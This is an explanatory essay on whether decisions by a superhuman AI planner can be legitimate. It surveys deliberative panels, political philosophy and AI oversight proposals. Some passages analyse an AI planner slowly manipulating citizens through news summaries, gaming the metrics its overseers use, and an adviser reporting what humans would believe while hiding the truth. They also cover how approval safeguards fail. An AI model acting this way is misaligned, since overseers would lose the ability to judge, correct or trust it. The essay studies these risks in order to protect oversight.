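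In May 2026, California opened an online discussion of AI to every resident rather than convening a mini-public. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists holding companies accountable for harm as one of the three most popular themes. Because people chose whether to take part, the result shows what interested Californians think, not necessarily what the state's population would think after studying the subject.

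In November 2025 Stanford's lab ran a deliberative poll on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India, in partnership with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring a person's approval before the agent completed an action.

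That ruling is reasonable if approval works as a safeguard. But in Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, testers approved a plainly dangerous command 86% of the time. Participants who knew this might have asked for a different safeguard or rejected the riskier uses. A ruling about values can therefore depend on a technical fact that looks minor.

Some people want mini-publics to have much more power over AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to help set the pace of development. They argue that companies and countries would slow down if they could trust their rivals to do the same, and that such trust requires both inspections and a witness every side believes.

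### AI as a mediator

AI can also help a panel find out what it agrees on. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described one such system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher known for his work on public debate. It works as follows:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
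2. A language model writes many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank them.
4. The system combines these predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the leading statements.
5. Members rank these statements and criticise the winner. The system then writes revised versions, and members vote again.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution (2026)* reports 5,734 British participants. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in about 56% of comparisons, and groups were less divided afterwards. The statements at first reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion, but gave minorities somewhat more weight after the round of criticism.

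A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), explains that the system was deliberately designed without addressing the quality of people's information. It can therefore produce a statement that everyone likes but that rests on a shared mistake. The paper also says that people would struggle to check a statement combining 1,000 opinions, since it might include views nobody had expressed. It suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, combining the tables' statements in groups of ten, and then combining the ten results. People could inspect the statement at each stage, but each stage could also drop a rare objection, as the summaries of the century plan dropped the topsoil.

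*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs (2026)* reports Volpe's more basic criticism that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation. Habermas did not think consensus should be the goal of every discussion. Tessler and colleagues reply that an AI mediator could also state exactly where people disagree, which might be more useful to a minister than a bland compromise.

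People may not want an AI mediator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes another study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it. *Habermolt (2026)* proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because even with a fast mediator, participants still have to read, write and come back. Representatives would save people time, but people would miss the learning that makes an informed ruling possible, so the result would be closer to substituted judgment than to deliberation.

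### Who frames the question and who uses the answer

Critics often say that organisers decide the result when they choose the question and the speakers. The European Conservative claimed that the president's advisers met the organisers of the French convention every fortnight to keep the debates on course. It also wrongly claimed that the convention heard only supporters of euthanasia, when opponents spoke too. Even when both sides speak, organisers can tilt a debate through the number, order and quality of the speakers they invite. The framing was less obvious in the companies' forum on AI agents, where participants discussed how agents should work and what they should do. That discussion took for granted that companies will build them.

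The Danish method is the best reply to this criticism, because the panel writes the questions and helps choose the experts. Stanford's lab instead asks outside academics and non-profit groups to check its briefing material for balance. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this can't remove all bias, since somebody still has to decide what goes into the material.

Panel members may also come to trust whoever briefs them. The Open University, in its teaching material on consensus conferences, asks whether members still count as lay people once they have acquired expertise. They may adopt the experts' priorities as they learn the facts. Experts who disagree in front of the panel reduce this danger, because members can see which claims are in dispute and ask why. The danger remains when all the experts share an assumption. For example, agricultural scientists might debate enclosed farms without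 mentioning that some people like to see cows from the train.

Governments also tend to use the answers that suit them. Macron promised to pass on the proposals of an earlier French convention, on the climate, "without filter", but his government then weakened or dropped many of them. Ireland's government, by contrast, held a referendum after its citizens' assembly considered abortion. In 2017, 64% of the assembly's voting members supported access to abortion without restriction as to reasons, and the following year about 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

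Defenders of mini-publics can reply that an elected parliament is entitled to reject advice, and that a rejected recommendation may still have been a good one. Both points are fair, but most of these panels have still not made rulings in the full sense, because the government can choose which of their answers to accept.

### When only AIs can brief the panel

Panels have done best when human experts understood the options and argued about them in public. The Danish panel on animals could hear from scientists who knew what gene technology could do and from people who objected to it. French members could ask a doctor what happens when a sedated patient takes days to die, then ask another doctor who drew the opposite conclusion. Someone else in the room might correct a misleading answer, so panel members did not have to understand everything themselves.

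For much of the century plan, organisers could still find such people. Demographers could disagree about the market towns, and farmers from a trial district could describe what it is like to work indoors. But only AIs could explain the parts that no person can trace. Organisers could invite several AIs from rival developers and let the panel cross-examine them, but no human expert could tell the panel which was right if they disagreed, and they might agree because they had learned from much the same data. Outside academics also couldn't check the briefing material for balance, because they wouldn't know what it had left out.

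The close match between AI chats and deliberative polls doesn't remove this difficulty. The chats were about subjects such as taxes and voting rules, where the models could learn from the large amount human experts had written, but nobody has written the equivalent for a superhuman plan.

Organisers could at least find out how much the briefing matters. They could give the same plan to ten panels, each with a different AI as its adviser, and compare the votes. If large majorities approved the plan on some panels and rejected it on others, the outcome would depend on the choice of adviser. Similar votes would be more reassuring, but they wouldn't rule out an error that all the advisers shared. Organisers could also repeat an old consensus conference with AIs as the only experts, and see whether the new panel missed anything the human experts had raised.

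Members would still know some things without an adviser's help. They could decide, much as the NICE council did, whether old people's wish to stay in their towns should matter more than slightly cheaper food. But they would have to trust somebody's forecast to know whether the plan forced them to choose between the two.

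## Does a ruling made without understanding give an AI's action legitimacy?

Suppose a country approves the century plan by 60% to 40% in a vote, although no voter fully understands it. The kidney patient's permission covered only her own body, but this ruling would also bind everyone who voted against it. Whether it may bind them depends on its *legitimacy*, the moral standing of a decision or decision-maker to settle a matter for others.

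### Being right, authorised and accountable

An engineer who floods a valley without permission lacks the authority to do so, even if she picked the best valley for a dam. A parliament that orders a dam in the wrong valley has the authority but makes a mistake. A judge with a job for life has the authority to settle a case and may settle it correctly, but hardly anyone can hold her accountable for a bad judgment.

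If voters would have approved a terrible plan just as readily, their approval is no evidence that this one is right. Their approval might still authorise the plan, just as a coin toss settles which football team kicks off without showing which team deserves to.

Accountability is harder to arrange. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in requiring that an institution be open about what it does, justify itself to somebody, and face penalties for doing badly. An AI could publish its reasoning, but voters can't remove it at the next election. They could vote out the minister who approved its plan, but if she had no way of seeing what was wrong with the plan, she would be answering only for her decision to trust the AI.

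### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that authority exists to serve the people under it. He held that an authority is normally legitimate if following its directives helps people act on the reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgment would. A hiker on a glacier already has reason to avoid crevasses, and she avoids more of them by obeying her guide, even if she doesn't understand ice.

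On this view, the vote on the century plan matters little. If the AI serves citizens' reasons better than they could themselves, they should follow it even if they never approved it. A 60% majority doesn't make its action legitimate if it serves those reasons worse. But Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, such as whom to marry. Citizens might think that giving up their country's market towns is such a matter.

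The hiker also needs a reason to think the guide is good. Rost considers Raz's theory the most promising route to legitimate AI authority, because people can judge a track record without following the reasoning behind it. But a superhuman planner would change the world in which people judge it. If it says it prevented four famines, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. It might also understand better than its overseers how to raise the scores they judge it by, and whether those scores still measure anything they care about. This worry is weaker where results are easy to see, such as whether the lights stay on, but much of the century plan concerns results that are harder to see.

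### Is a fair vote enough?

On a purely procedural view, a decision is legitimate because of how people made it. Citizens disagree about what is worth having, none of them has a better claim to rule than the others, and a vote gives each an equal say. The 60% majority therefore authorises the century plan however little the voters understood, as long as nobody rigged the count or lied to them. This view is attractive for value questions, which have no correct answer to check a decision against. But Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), points out that it could justify a process that plainly led to a bad decision just because people took part and were treated with respect.

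The philosopher David Estlund objects that if fairness were all that mattered, a country could make its laws by tossing a coin, which also gives everyone equal influence. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he requires a procedure to be acceptable to all qualified (roughly, all reasonable) points of view and to do better than chance at finding good decisions. A jury's verdict, unlike a coin toss, binds people even when it is wrong, because a trial examines the evidence.

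Voters who approve every plan are no better than a coin flip at telling good plans from bad ones, so they contribute nothing to this second requirement. The procedure as a whole might still meet it, because if 95% of the AI's plans are good, the AI and the voters together do far better than chance. All of that success comes from the AI, so the dispute becomes whether every reasonable person could accept the AI's role.

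Estlund thinks reasonable people could reject rule by human experts. He grants that some people may know more about what a country should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Any group of experts may have biases that nobody has identified, so people can reasonably object to living under its rule. The same suspicion seems at least as reasonable towards an AI, since its training may have produced aims that its developers never noticed. The suspicion might become less reasonable if the AI produced excellent results for fifty years.

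A large electorate doesn't reliably make up for ignorance either. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed how the reliability of a majority depends on that of each voter. Suppose 10,001 people vote independently on a question with a right answer. If each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if that chance falls to 49%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. A summary that misled each voter very slightly could therefore make a reliable majority nearly always wrong.

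### Citizens choose the aims, experts choose the means

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes a division of labour in *The Rule of the Many* (1996), in which citizens choose a society's aims and how to trade them off, while politicians, officials and experts work out the means. Voters don't need to understand how a central bank sets interest rates to decide how much unemployment they would accept for lower inflation. On this view, citizens who didn't understand the century plan could still authorise it, if they had chosen its aims and the plan really pursued them.

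The division between aims and means works badly when the means change what the aim amounts to. Suppose citizens decide that nobody should go hungry in a bad year. A planner could store grain, ration food by recording what everyone eats, or put a drug in the water that suppresses appetite. The drug would stop people from feeling hungry, but hardly anyone would say they had voted for it. Human officials wouldn't suggest it, because they share the voters' idea of what food is for.

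Today's AI models have enough information about people to reject the drug too, but subtler cases are more worrying. Suppose citizens choose to keep the market towns, and the planner pays 300 families in each to live there and run the shops. Citizens might then realise that they had wanted towns where people live for their own reasons. Henry Richardson argued in *Democratic Autonomy* (2002) that people often work out their ends while considering the means, so officials who choose the means also partly choose the ends.

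Thomas Christiano could reply that experts should return to the citizens whenever a method affects something else the citizens care about. That seems right, but somebody has to notice the effect. In a 2012 essay, he relied partly on overlapping understanding. Civil servants follow much of what economists tell them, politicians follow much of what the civil servants say, and journalists and voters follow some of what the politicians say. If the planner were a superhuman AI, this chain would be missing its first link, because no person would fully understand the planner.

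He also thinks institutions must treat people as equals in a way that people can recognise. Rost doubts that citizens could tell whether a far more capable authority was doing so. If the plan closed more clinics in the north than in the south, northerners would have to rely on the planner's own account to know whether they were bearing a fair share of some larger burden or the planner was neglecting them.

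### The threat of algocracy

Danaher uses *algocracy* for government through computer programs that structure what people can do and know. He doesn't mean that machines seize power. His example is Amazon's "chaotic" storage system, which puts goods wherever there is shelf space, so that a book may lie next to a saucepan. It wastes less room than human shelving, and workers know what it is for, but they can't find anything without the computer. Danaher fears that public decisions will go the same way, one helpful system at a time:

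1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves less room for both.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher argues that a state that treats citizens as equals must let them examine and challenge the factors behind its coercion, though not every line of code. He therefore thinks a rough idea of a system is not enough, as when taxpayers know that a program picks out likely tax cheats but not what triggers it.

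Another reply is that citizens already rely on experts they can't follow. Danaher accepts this but sees it as a compromise that people should escape if they can, and that gets worse as the gap in understanding widens. He isn't satisfied with his own remedies. Human review fails if no human can interpret the system, and if only specialists can, it gives them power over everyone else. Giving every citizen an AI assistant might deepen the dependence. He cites teams of people and chess computers, in which strong players could be a handicap because they overruled the machine too often. Chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds very little.

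Danaher treats lost understanding as a serious drawback to weigh against better and sometimes fairer results, and he doesn't conclude that people should dismantle these systems. They can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and the legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that they can protect minorities from officials' hidden prejudices. Weighing the drawback against these benefits is more convincing than treating Danaher's first premise as an absolute rule, which no modern state would meet.

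In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar argues that those who use computer systems to govern owe an explanation to the whole community, not just to the person whose benefits they cut. His reason is that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority.

This may demand less than it seems to. Citizens who don't understand the power grid could still establish that parliament had authorised the planner, what instructions it had received and who could stop it. They would also need to know that the planner had followed its instructions. Ordinary inspectors could check an exact limit, such as ninety days of food reserves, but they might have no way to tell whether the planner had followed an instruction like "treat every region fairly". An opponent could say that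 nobody has a duty to explain what can't be explained. On Lazar's view, the duty presumably remains, so nobody should govern with a system that can't be explained.

### Adopting an AI's moral advice

Citizens who don't know how to decide might ask the AI what would be right and vote accordingly. Philosophers use the term *moral testimony* for a moral claim that someone accepts on another person's word, and they disagree about whether there is anything wrong with relying on it.

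David Enoch defends moral deference in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). He imagines a citizen deciding whether to support a war, who has a friend with better judgment about such wars. If the citizen relies on her own judgment instead of her friend's, she is more likely to support an unjust war, and she puts other people at risk for the sake of her independence. Someone who was right about moral questions 60% of the time would have a similar reason to defer to an AI that was right 90% of the time.

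Alison Hills argued in 2009 that such a person still lacks *moral understanding*, the ability to see why something is wrong and apply the reason to new cases. Suppose a voter opposes closing a clinic because an AI told her the closure would be unfair. When the council proposes cutting a bus route the next year, she can't tell whether the same reason applies and has to ask again. Hills also thinks acting well involves responding to the reasons that make an action right, which this voter can't do. Enoch can answer that the patients care more about keeping their clinic than about how good her reasons are.

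Sarah McGrath raises a prior problem. People can test a weather forecaster by waiting to see whether it rains, but they have no independent way to check the moral facts, so they can only compare an adviser's answers with their own. An AI could therefore show that it was reliable most easily on questions where people were already confident, and hardly at all where they needed advice. Enoch's citizen might have noticed that her friend's views seemed wrong at first and right on reflection. But if the adviser were a persuasive AI, it might have shaped her reflection too.

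Even if the AI is usually right, a country's majority decisions can become less accurate when everyone follows its advice. Suppose 1,001 citizens each have a 60% chance of being right about a moral question and make independent errors. Their majority is almost certain to be right. If they all adopt the advice of an AI that is right 90% of the time, each citizen becomes much more likely to be right, but the majority is now right only 90% of the time. Real citizens share many prejudices, so their majority would rarely do as well without the AI as this example suggests.

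Asking people also becomes pointless if they defer to the AI's opinion, because the majority then only repeats the AI's answer.

### Bills and treaties that nobody has read

On 24 October 2001, the US House of Representatives passed the Patriot Act by 357 votes to 66. The bill was more than 300 pages long, and members had first seen the final version the day before. The Senate passed it by 98 to 1. Few members of either chamber can have read it properly, but nearly everyone accepted that it was law.

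Several things supported the law's legitimacy besides the vote. Lawyers in the Justice Department and Congress understood the text, because they had written it. Opponents criticised it publicly. Congress also set many of the new surveillance powers to expire after four years, so members had to debate them again. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the act had never authorised the government to collect nearly every American's phone records, and Congress ended the programme. But that correction came only after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked secret documents in 2013, because opponents and courts can do little about a programme that nobody outside the government knows about.

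Voters face the same problem with treaties. In June 2008 the Irish voted on the Treaty of Lisbon, a long set of amendments to earlier European treaties that made little sense without them. One slogan was "If you don't know, vote no", and 53% voted no. In a survey for the government, 42% of those who had voted no cited a lack of information or understanding. Ireland then obtained guarantees on subjects such as tax, military neutrality and its seat on the European Commission, and 67% approved the treaty in October 2009. Critics complained that the government had kept asking until it got the answer it wanted. Even so, voting no had been a sensible way for people to say they didn't understand the treaty. It did little harm, because the European Union carried on under the old treaties, and it led to a better explanation and better terms.

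The century plan would lack much of this support. Sceptical citizens and rival AIs could oppose it, but no Justice Department lawyer would understand all of it. Parliament could make the plan's powers expire, which would help end a food subsidy but would not restore lost topsoil. Legislators also have to live under the laws they pass, which gives them a reason to be careful that an AI may not have.

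These supports might also fail together. Rost notes that a central bank can be hard to follow and still have to answer to a legislature that can see whether prices are rising and replace the governor. With a radically more capable AI, the public's understanding, the legislature's questions and the threat of dismissal would all depend on people being able to judge its performance, so if they lost that ability, they would lose all three. The example of unread bills is therefore a good argument for accepting approval without full understanding when somebody independent does understand and the country can reverse the decision, but a much weaker argument for a plan that meets neither condition.

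### The dispute of November 2026

Leaders of the AI companies argued in public that month about whether people should hand over decisions to AI at all. On 18 November, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, published *The Silent Consensus* (2026), a statement of his own views adapted from a lecture at Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told his audience that much of the industry expects AI to end up running companies and governments because people in it think this is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. He rejected the idea, pointing out that AI had put far fewer people out of work than those who hold it would have predicted. He admitted that he could be wrong if companies run by AI began to beat those run by people.

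A week later, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". She also reported that he thinks people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions, and that a spokesperson said Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

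Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’* (Nash, 2026) quotes his argument that a society should not give up legitimacy or the right to govern itself in order to be more efficient or more secure. Defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it decides better and faster than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but says his argument would hold even if it were true. He thinks the same argument rules out government by AI, but not letting AI drive a car or design a drug, which he considers often desirable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

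Amodei's rivals had already taken a similar position. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Amodei accused unnamed competitors of repeating such slogans while building the same products as everyone else. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, suggests that the two sides may be closer in practice than they sound. That seems right, since they all say that people should govern and they all sell increasingly autonomous systems.

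Like Estlund, Amodei denies that deciding better gives anyone the right to rule. But his distinction between governing and doing a task is hard to apply to the century plan. Writing a plan is a task, and parliament would still vote on it. If its members approved whatever the AI wrote, though, the AI would in effect be governing, even though nobody had handed it power. Altman came nearer to this problem when he told the UN Security Council in September that AI systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control". A country might keep formal control long after it had stopped understanding what it was approving.

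The journalist Garrison Lovely objects that all this starts too late. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), he argues that a legitimate process would first have asked the public whether to build a technology meant to replace human labour, and he is sure they would have said no. Amodei has said he would like democratic governments to have some form of joint oversight, though he expects this to take years. Lovely answers that the companies may have built the technology by then. Citizens would have had no say in whether to build the planner. They would first get a vote when it presented its plan, and by then their farms and power stations might already depend on it.

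## What can people still decide when they cannot follow the plan?

A government could ask citizens questions they can grasp, such as what next year should look like or whether the planner has been right before, instead of asking whether the century plan is good. Writers on AI safety have proposed several such substitutes. Each helps only if people can learn something about the harder question from the answer to the easier one.

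### Ruling on next year only

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is mainly about how to make an AI report truthfully what it knows, but its appendices also sketch how people could direct an AI whose plans they can't follow. The AI answers only narrow questions with clear answers, such as whether a person is alive and fed, or whether the person is an actor hired to look happy on camera. People use these answers to decide which near-future people to trust with the next decision, and by default they pick themselves a day later. Those people choose their own successors, and so on. The AI predicts the choices along the whole chain and takes the action that the last people in it would like best.

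With years instead of days, the first three links for the century plan might look like this:

1. In 2027, citizens compare several predicted versions of 2028. They pick one in which people are healthy and free to argue, and leave 2029 to those people.
2. In 2028, citizens have watched a trial district of enclosed farms for a year. They use what they have learned to choose among versions of 2029.
3. In 2029, citizens choose among versions of 2030, perhaps with views about indoor farming that nobody held in 2027.

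Nobody in 2027 has to rule on life in 2090. By then, the people deciding might find enclosed farms as familiar as tractors.

The scheme assumes that the AI answers honestly, that it can keep people safe while it carries out complicated plans, and that the hardest value questions can wait, though some of them can't. Life in 2028 would look much the same whether or not crews had begun to strip the topsoil. Christiano and colleagues reply that the AI can assume later people would rather keep their options, so it doesn't need to know what they will want. That would probably protect the topsoil, but the AI would still be acting on its own prediction of what later people will think, which people living now can't check.

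Small errors could also build up. If citizens have a 2% chance each year of handing decisions to people who judge badly, their chance of avoiding this is 94% over three years but only 13% over a hundred. The outlook is much better if people can recover from mistakes. With the same 2% risk, a country that has a 20% chance each year of correcting itself after going wrong will be on course about 91% of the time in the long run. Errors are therefore most dangerous when they weaken people's ability to notice errors.

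Manipulation could escape objection if it changed people's views slowly enough. Suppose 80% of citizens in 2027 would refuse a plan that nobody could explain to them. The planner writes most of the news summaries they read, and these summaries lower that share by two points a year. Each year's citizens object to the next year's views only if the share drops by more than three points, since smaller changes look like ordinary shifts in opinion. Nobody would object to any single year's change, but by 2037 the share would have fallen to 60%.

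| Judges | People they judge | Would refuse an unexplained plan | Drop the judges see | Drop since 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens of 2027 | Citizens of 2028 | 78% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Citizens of 2028 | Citizens of 2029 | 76% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Citizens of 2029 | Citizens of 2030 | 74% | 2 points | 6 points |

By 2057, the share is 20%. Each year's citizens approved people much like themselves, but the citizens of 2027 would never have chosen those of 2057. Comparing every year with 2027 would reveal the drift by 2029, but it would also flag cases where people had changed their minds for good reasons.

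Christiano and colleagues describe a stranger case in which a brilliant marketer makes a ten-second advertisement. Five years after watching it, a man decides to devote his life to making paperclips, and nothing in his reasoning along the way looks wrong. They suggest comparing him with the versions of himself who saw other advertisements. If nearly all of them think paperclips are a poor use of a life, the AI should discount the one who disagrees. But this comparison can mislead. If most possible mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad, the sane person breathing ordinary air would be in the minority. Christiano and colleagues would therefore also favour conditions close to those in which humans have always lived, which would count against most of the century plan.

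Another safeguard is to have people in one possible future judge a different one. If they rated their own, a planner could score well by making them easy to please. The safeguard works only if people understand the future they are judging. If it is so strange that they can tell only whether its inhabitants seem content, they will end up relying on the opinions of people whom the planner may have manipulated.

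Christiano and colleagues admit it is "not at all clear" that the chain leads to a good outcome, but say people face much the same problem without AI. Everyone already relies on their future self to judge wisely. The comparison is fair for ordinary mistakes, but less reassuring if a capable planner is looking for changes too small for each year's judges to notice.

### Seeing a preview and keeping a veto

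People could instead look at the plan's predicted outcome and refuse the plan if they dislike what they see. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, considers having a "Last Judge" review the predicted outcome before an AI starts acting on what humanity would want if it knew more. The judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that the safest design would need such a judge.

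He lets the judge reject an outcome but not edit it, because anyone who could edit it would in effect be taking over the world. Repeated refusals can also give the judge control over the outcome, since someone who looks through enough futures will find one that suits them, so he would allow about three tries. Choosing among three futures gives the judge log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence, while choosing among sixteen would give four.

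In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom calls a similar step *ratification*. A separate AI, which only answers questions, forecasts what the main AI would do. It could show people pictures of the future, statistics on how well people live, and the life stories of randomly selected inhabitants. It could also point out things they hadn't thought to ask about. Bostrom thinks that, on balance, it would be prudent to give people a preview and a simple veto they could use only a few times. He worries that if people could adjust every detail, they would fit the future too closely to their present tastes.

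A preview would expose a gross error, such as a future with nobody in it. It helps less when the future is merely shocking. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that the federal government had ended slavery in every state. Even most abolitionists would recoil from marriages between black and white people, and might wonder whether abolition had been a mistake. He thinks a good future is certain to horrify people today in some way, because moral progress would change things they now take for granted.

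If so, a refusal out of shock may carry almost no information. Suppose one previewed future in five is bad, and the judge is shocked into refusing 99% of the bad ones and 90% of the good ones. After a refusal, the chance that the future was bad is about 22%, barely above the initial 20%. An approval would be much stronger evidence, since only about 2% of approved futures would be bad, but the judge would have turned down nine good futures out of ten. And if a planner knew what people found pleasant and designed its futures to match, an approval would be weaker evidence too.

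A refusal is more informative when the judge gives a reason. An American in 1800 who was disgusted by a mixed marriage would have struggled to say whom it harmed, whereas anyone shown a famine could answer immediately. The judge could also read more of the inhabitants' life stories and decide again a month later, once the first shock had faded. Yudkowsky limits the judge to a yes or no to keep the judge from steering the outcome, but this leaves no room for reasons.

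Reasons don't always settle the matter, though. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the judge sees parents grieving because the AI has turned their babies into minds that no longer grow into ordinary people. The future's philosophers have wise-sounding justifications for the change. Yudkowsky hopes this won't happen, but says that if he wrote down ten questions like this, he wouldn't get all ten right.

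### Approving limits and steps that can be undone

Citizens can also leave the outcome open and set limits on what the planner may do along the way. They might require every region to keep ninety days of food reserves, and let the planner take any step that respects this limit and that the country can undo. Citizens can then undo a step if they dislike the result, even if they didn't foresee the problem, as long as they notice it while the step is still reversible.

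Being this safe means rejecting some good plans. Of the 1,000 plans used earlier to compare reviewers, 950 are acceptable and 50 are not. Suppose 30% of the acceptable plans and 60% of the unacceptable ones include a step that nobody can undo.

| | Acceptable plans | Unacceptable plans |
|---|---|---|
| Refused because a step is irreversible | 285 | 30 |
| Allowed to begin | 665 | 20 |

The share of plans that are unacceptable falls from 5% to 2.9%, and the country has a chance to reverse the 20 bad plans that remain, but it gives up 285 good ones. That is worthwhile if the average bad plan it refuses would have done at least 9.5 times as much harm as a good one does good. Refusal is easily justified when a plan could cause a permanent famine, but not when it might spoil a few views. A strict rule against irreversible steps would have forbidden the eradication of smallpox, which was meant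 to be permanent.

A country could postpone irreversible steps instead of refusing them, but waiting can also do harm. If the century plan prevents 200,000 famine deaths, spread evenly over the hundred years, delaying it for a ten-year trial means about 20,000 more people die. Doing nothing can also be irreversible. Young people were already leaving the market towns, so the towns might empty during the trial.

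People also find it hard to tell which steps can be undone. The planner could close the open farms one at a time and keep every field intact, but after thirty years the farmers who knew how to work the fields would have retired and nobody would make the machinery. Together, the closures would be irreversible, even though each one could have been reversed when it happened. The country could guard against this by reopening a few farms every ten years, which would show whether it could still go back and would preserve some of the skills. Citizens would have to pay for this, and they could easily understand what they were paying for.

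Limits on actions also don't prevent slow changes in people. If the news summaries made citizens fond of the new cities, nobody would want to return to the old towns, even though the country still could.

### Trusting the adviser's record

The minister might judge the planner by its record instead of evaluating the plan. If it had answered thousands of questions that people could check, all without error, she would have some reason to believe its forecasts of crop disease in 2090.

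Christiano and colleagues use the example of a diamond in a vault to show what could go wrong. An AI operates the vault's defences in ways too complicated for people to follow, and people watch the diamond through a camera. They train the AI to answer questions about the vault, using simple cases where they know what happened. Two kinds of adviser could pass this training. A *direct translator* reports what the AI knows about the vault. A *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after watching the camera. If a thief leaves a perfect fake, the translator says the diamond is gone and the simulator says it is still there.

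A good record does rule out carelessness. An adviser that is right 99% of the time has less than one chance in 20,000 of answering 1,000 independent questions without a mistake. But the translator and the simulator would both have perfect records on questions that people can answer correctly. They differ only when people would be fooled, which is when the minister most needs the truth. Human mistakes make the problem worse, because if the people marking the answers get five of the thousand wrong, the simulator will agree with them and the translator will appear to have made five errors.

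The record still has some value. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible, at first sight, that an AI trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, though they see no guarantee that it would. The AI already understands the situation, they reason, and may only need to put that understanding into words. If limited to today's methods, they would train several advisers in different ways and treat an action as suspect if even one reported tampering. An adviser that repeats what people would believe is unlikely to raise an alarm that people wouldn't have raised themselves. The method would fail if developers rewarded advisers for sounding alarmed.

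They would also train some advisers on information kept from the AI that makes the predictions, so that it couldn't be sure what people could check. Similarly, the minister could have soil surveyed in secret, ask the planner about the same fields, and compare its answers with the results. A planner that only told her what she would have believed without the survey would get some fields wrong. Correct answers would show that the planner was honest about soil that people could measure, but they wouldn't show whether it was honest about effects that no survey could reach.

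Yudkowsky's general rule is that people should trust nothing until they have seen it work better than they do themselves. He adds that parts people trust separately may not be trustworthy together. A planner with excellent records on harvests and on housing would therefore need a new record for a plan that changed both at once. People may never be able to build such a record on value questions, for the reason McGrath gave about moral advice.

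### Keeping the gap small

All of these proposals accept that the planner is far more capable than the people who rule on its plans. On 30 November 2026, while AI companies were arguing about whether people should hand over decisions to AI, OpenAI proposed limiting how much more capable than people AI becomes. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, calls for AI to increase people's power and leave them in control. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports two principles: AI companies should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and nobody should pass a threshold without showing that sufficient safeguards are in place. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

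Altman and Brockman argue that even if the AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

The argument is weaker if control means only that the AI obeys, since a perfectly aligned AI would arguably respect people's wish to stay in control and stop when they told it to. It is convincing if control includes being able to judge what the AI is doing, because citizens also need to know when to tell it to stop. If the century plan were slowly making life worse in ways nobody could trace, a working off switch would be little use to them. A perfectly aligned planner would presumably warn them, but they would have to take its word that it was perfectly aligned.

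OpenAI suggests measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that always gives the right word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a lower score is better. Constantin reports that OpenAI calls this measure its "closest approximation of model IQ", and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it the week before and published the company's scores.

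Perplexity might rank models fairly well, but it is an odd measure of how far they exceed people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next word than even small language models of the time, though nobody would have trusted those models to plan a simple event. Two systems with the same perplexity can also differ greatly in what they achieve if one runs as a single assistant and the other as a thousand copies working for a month.

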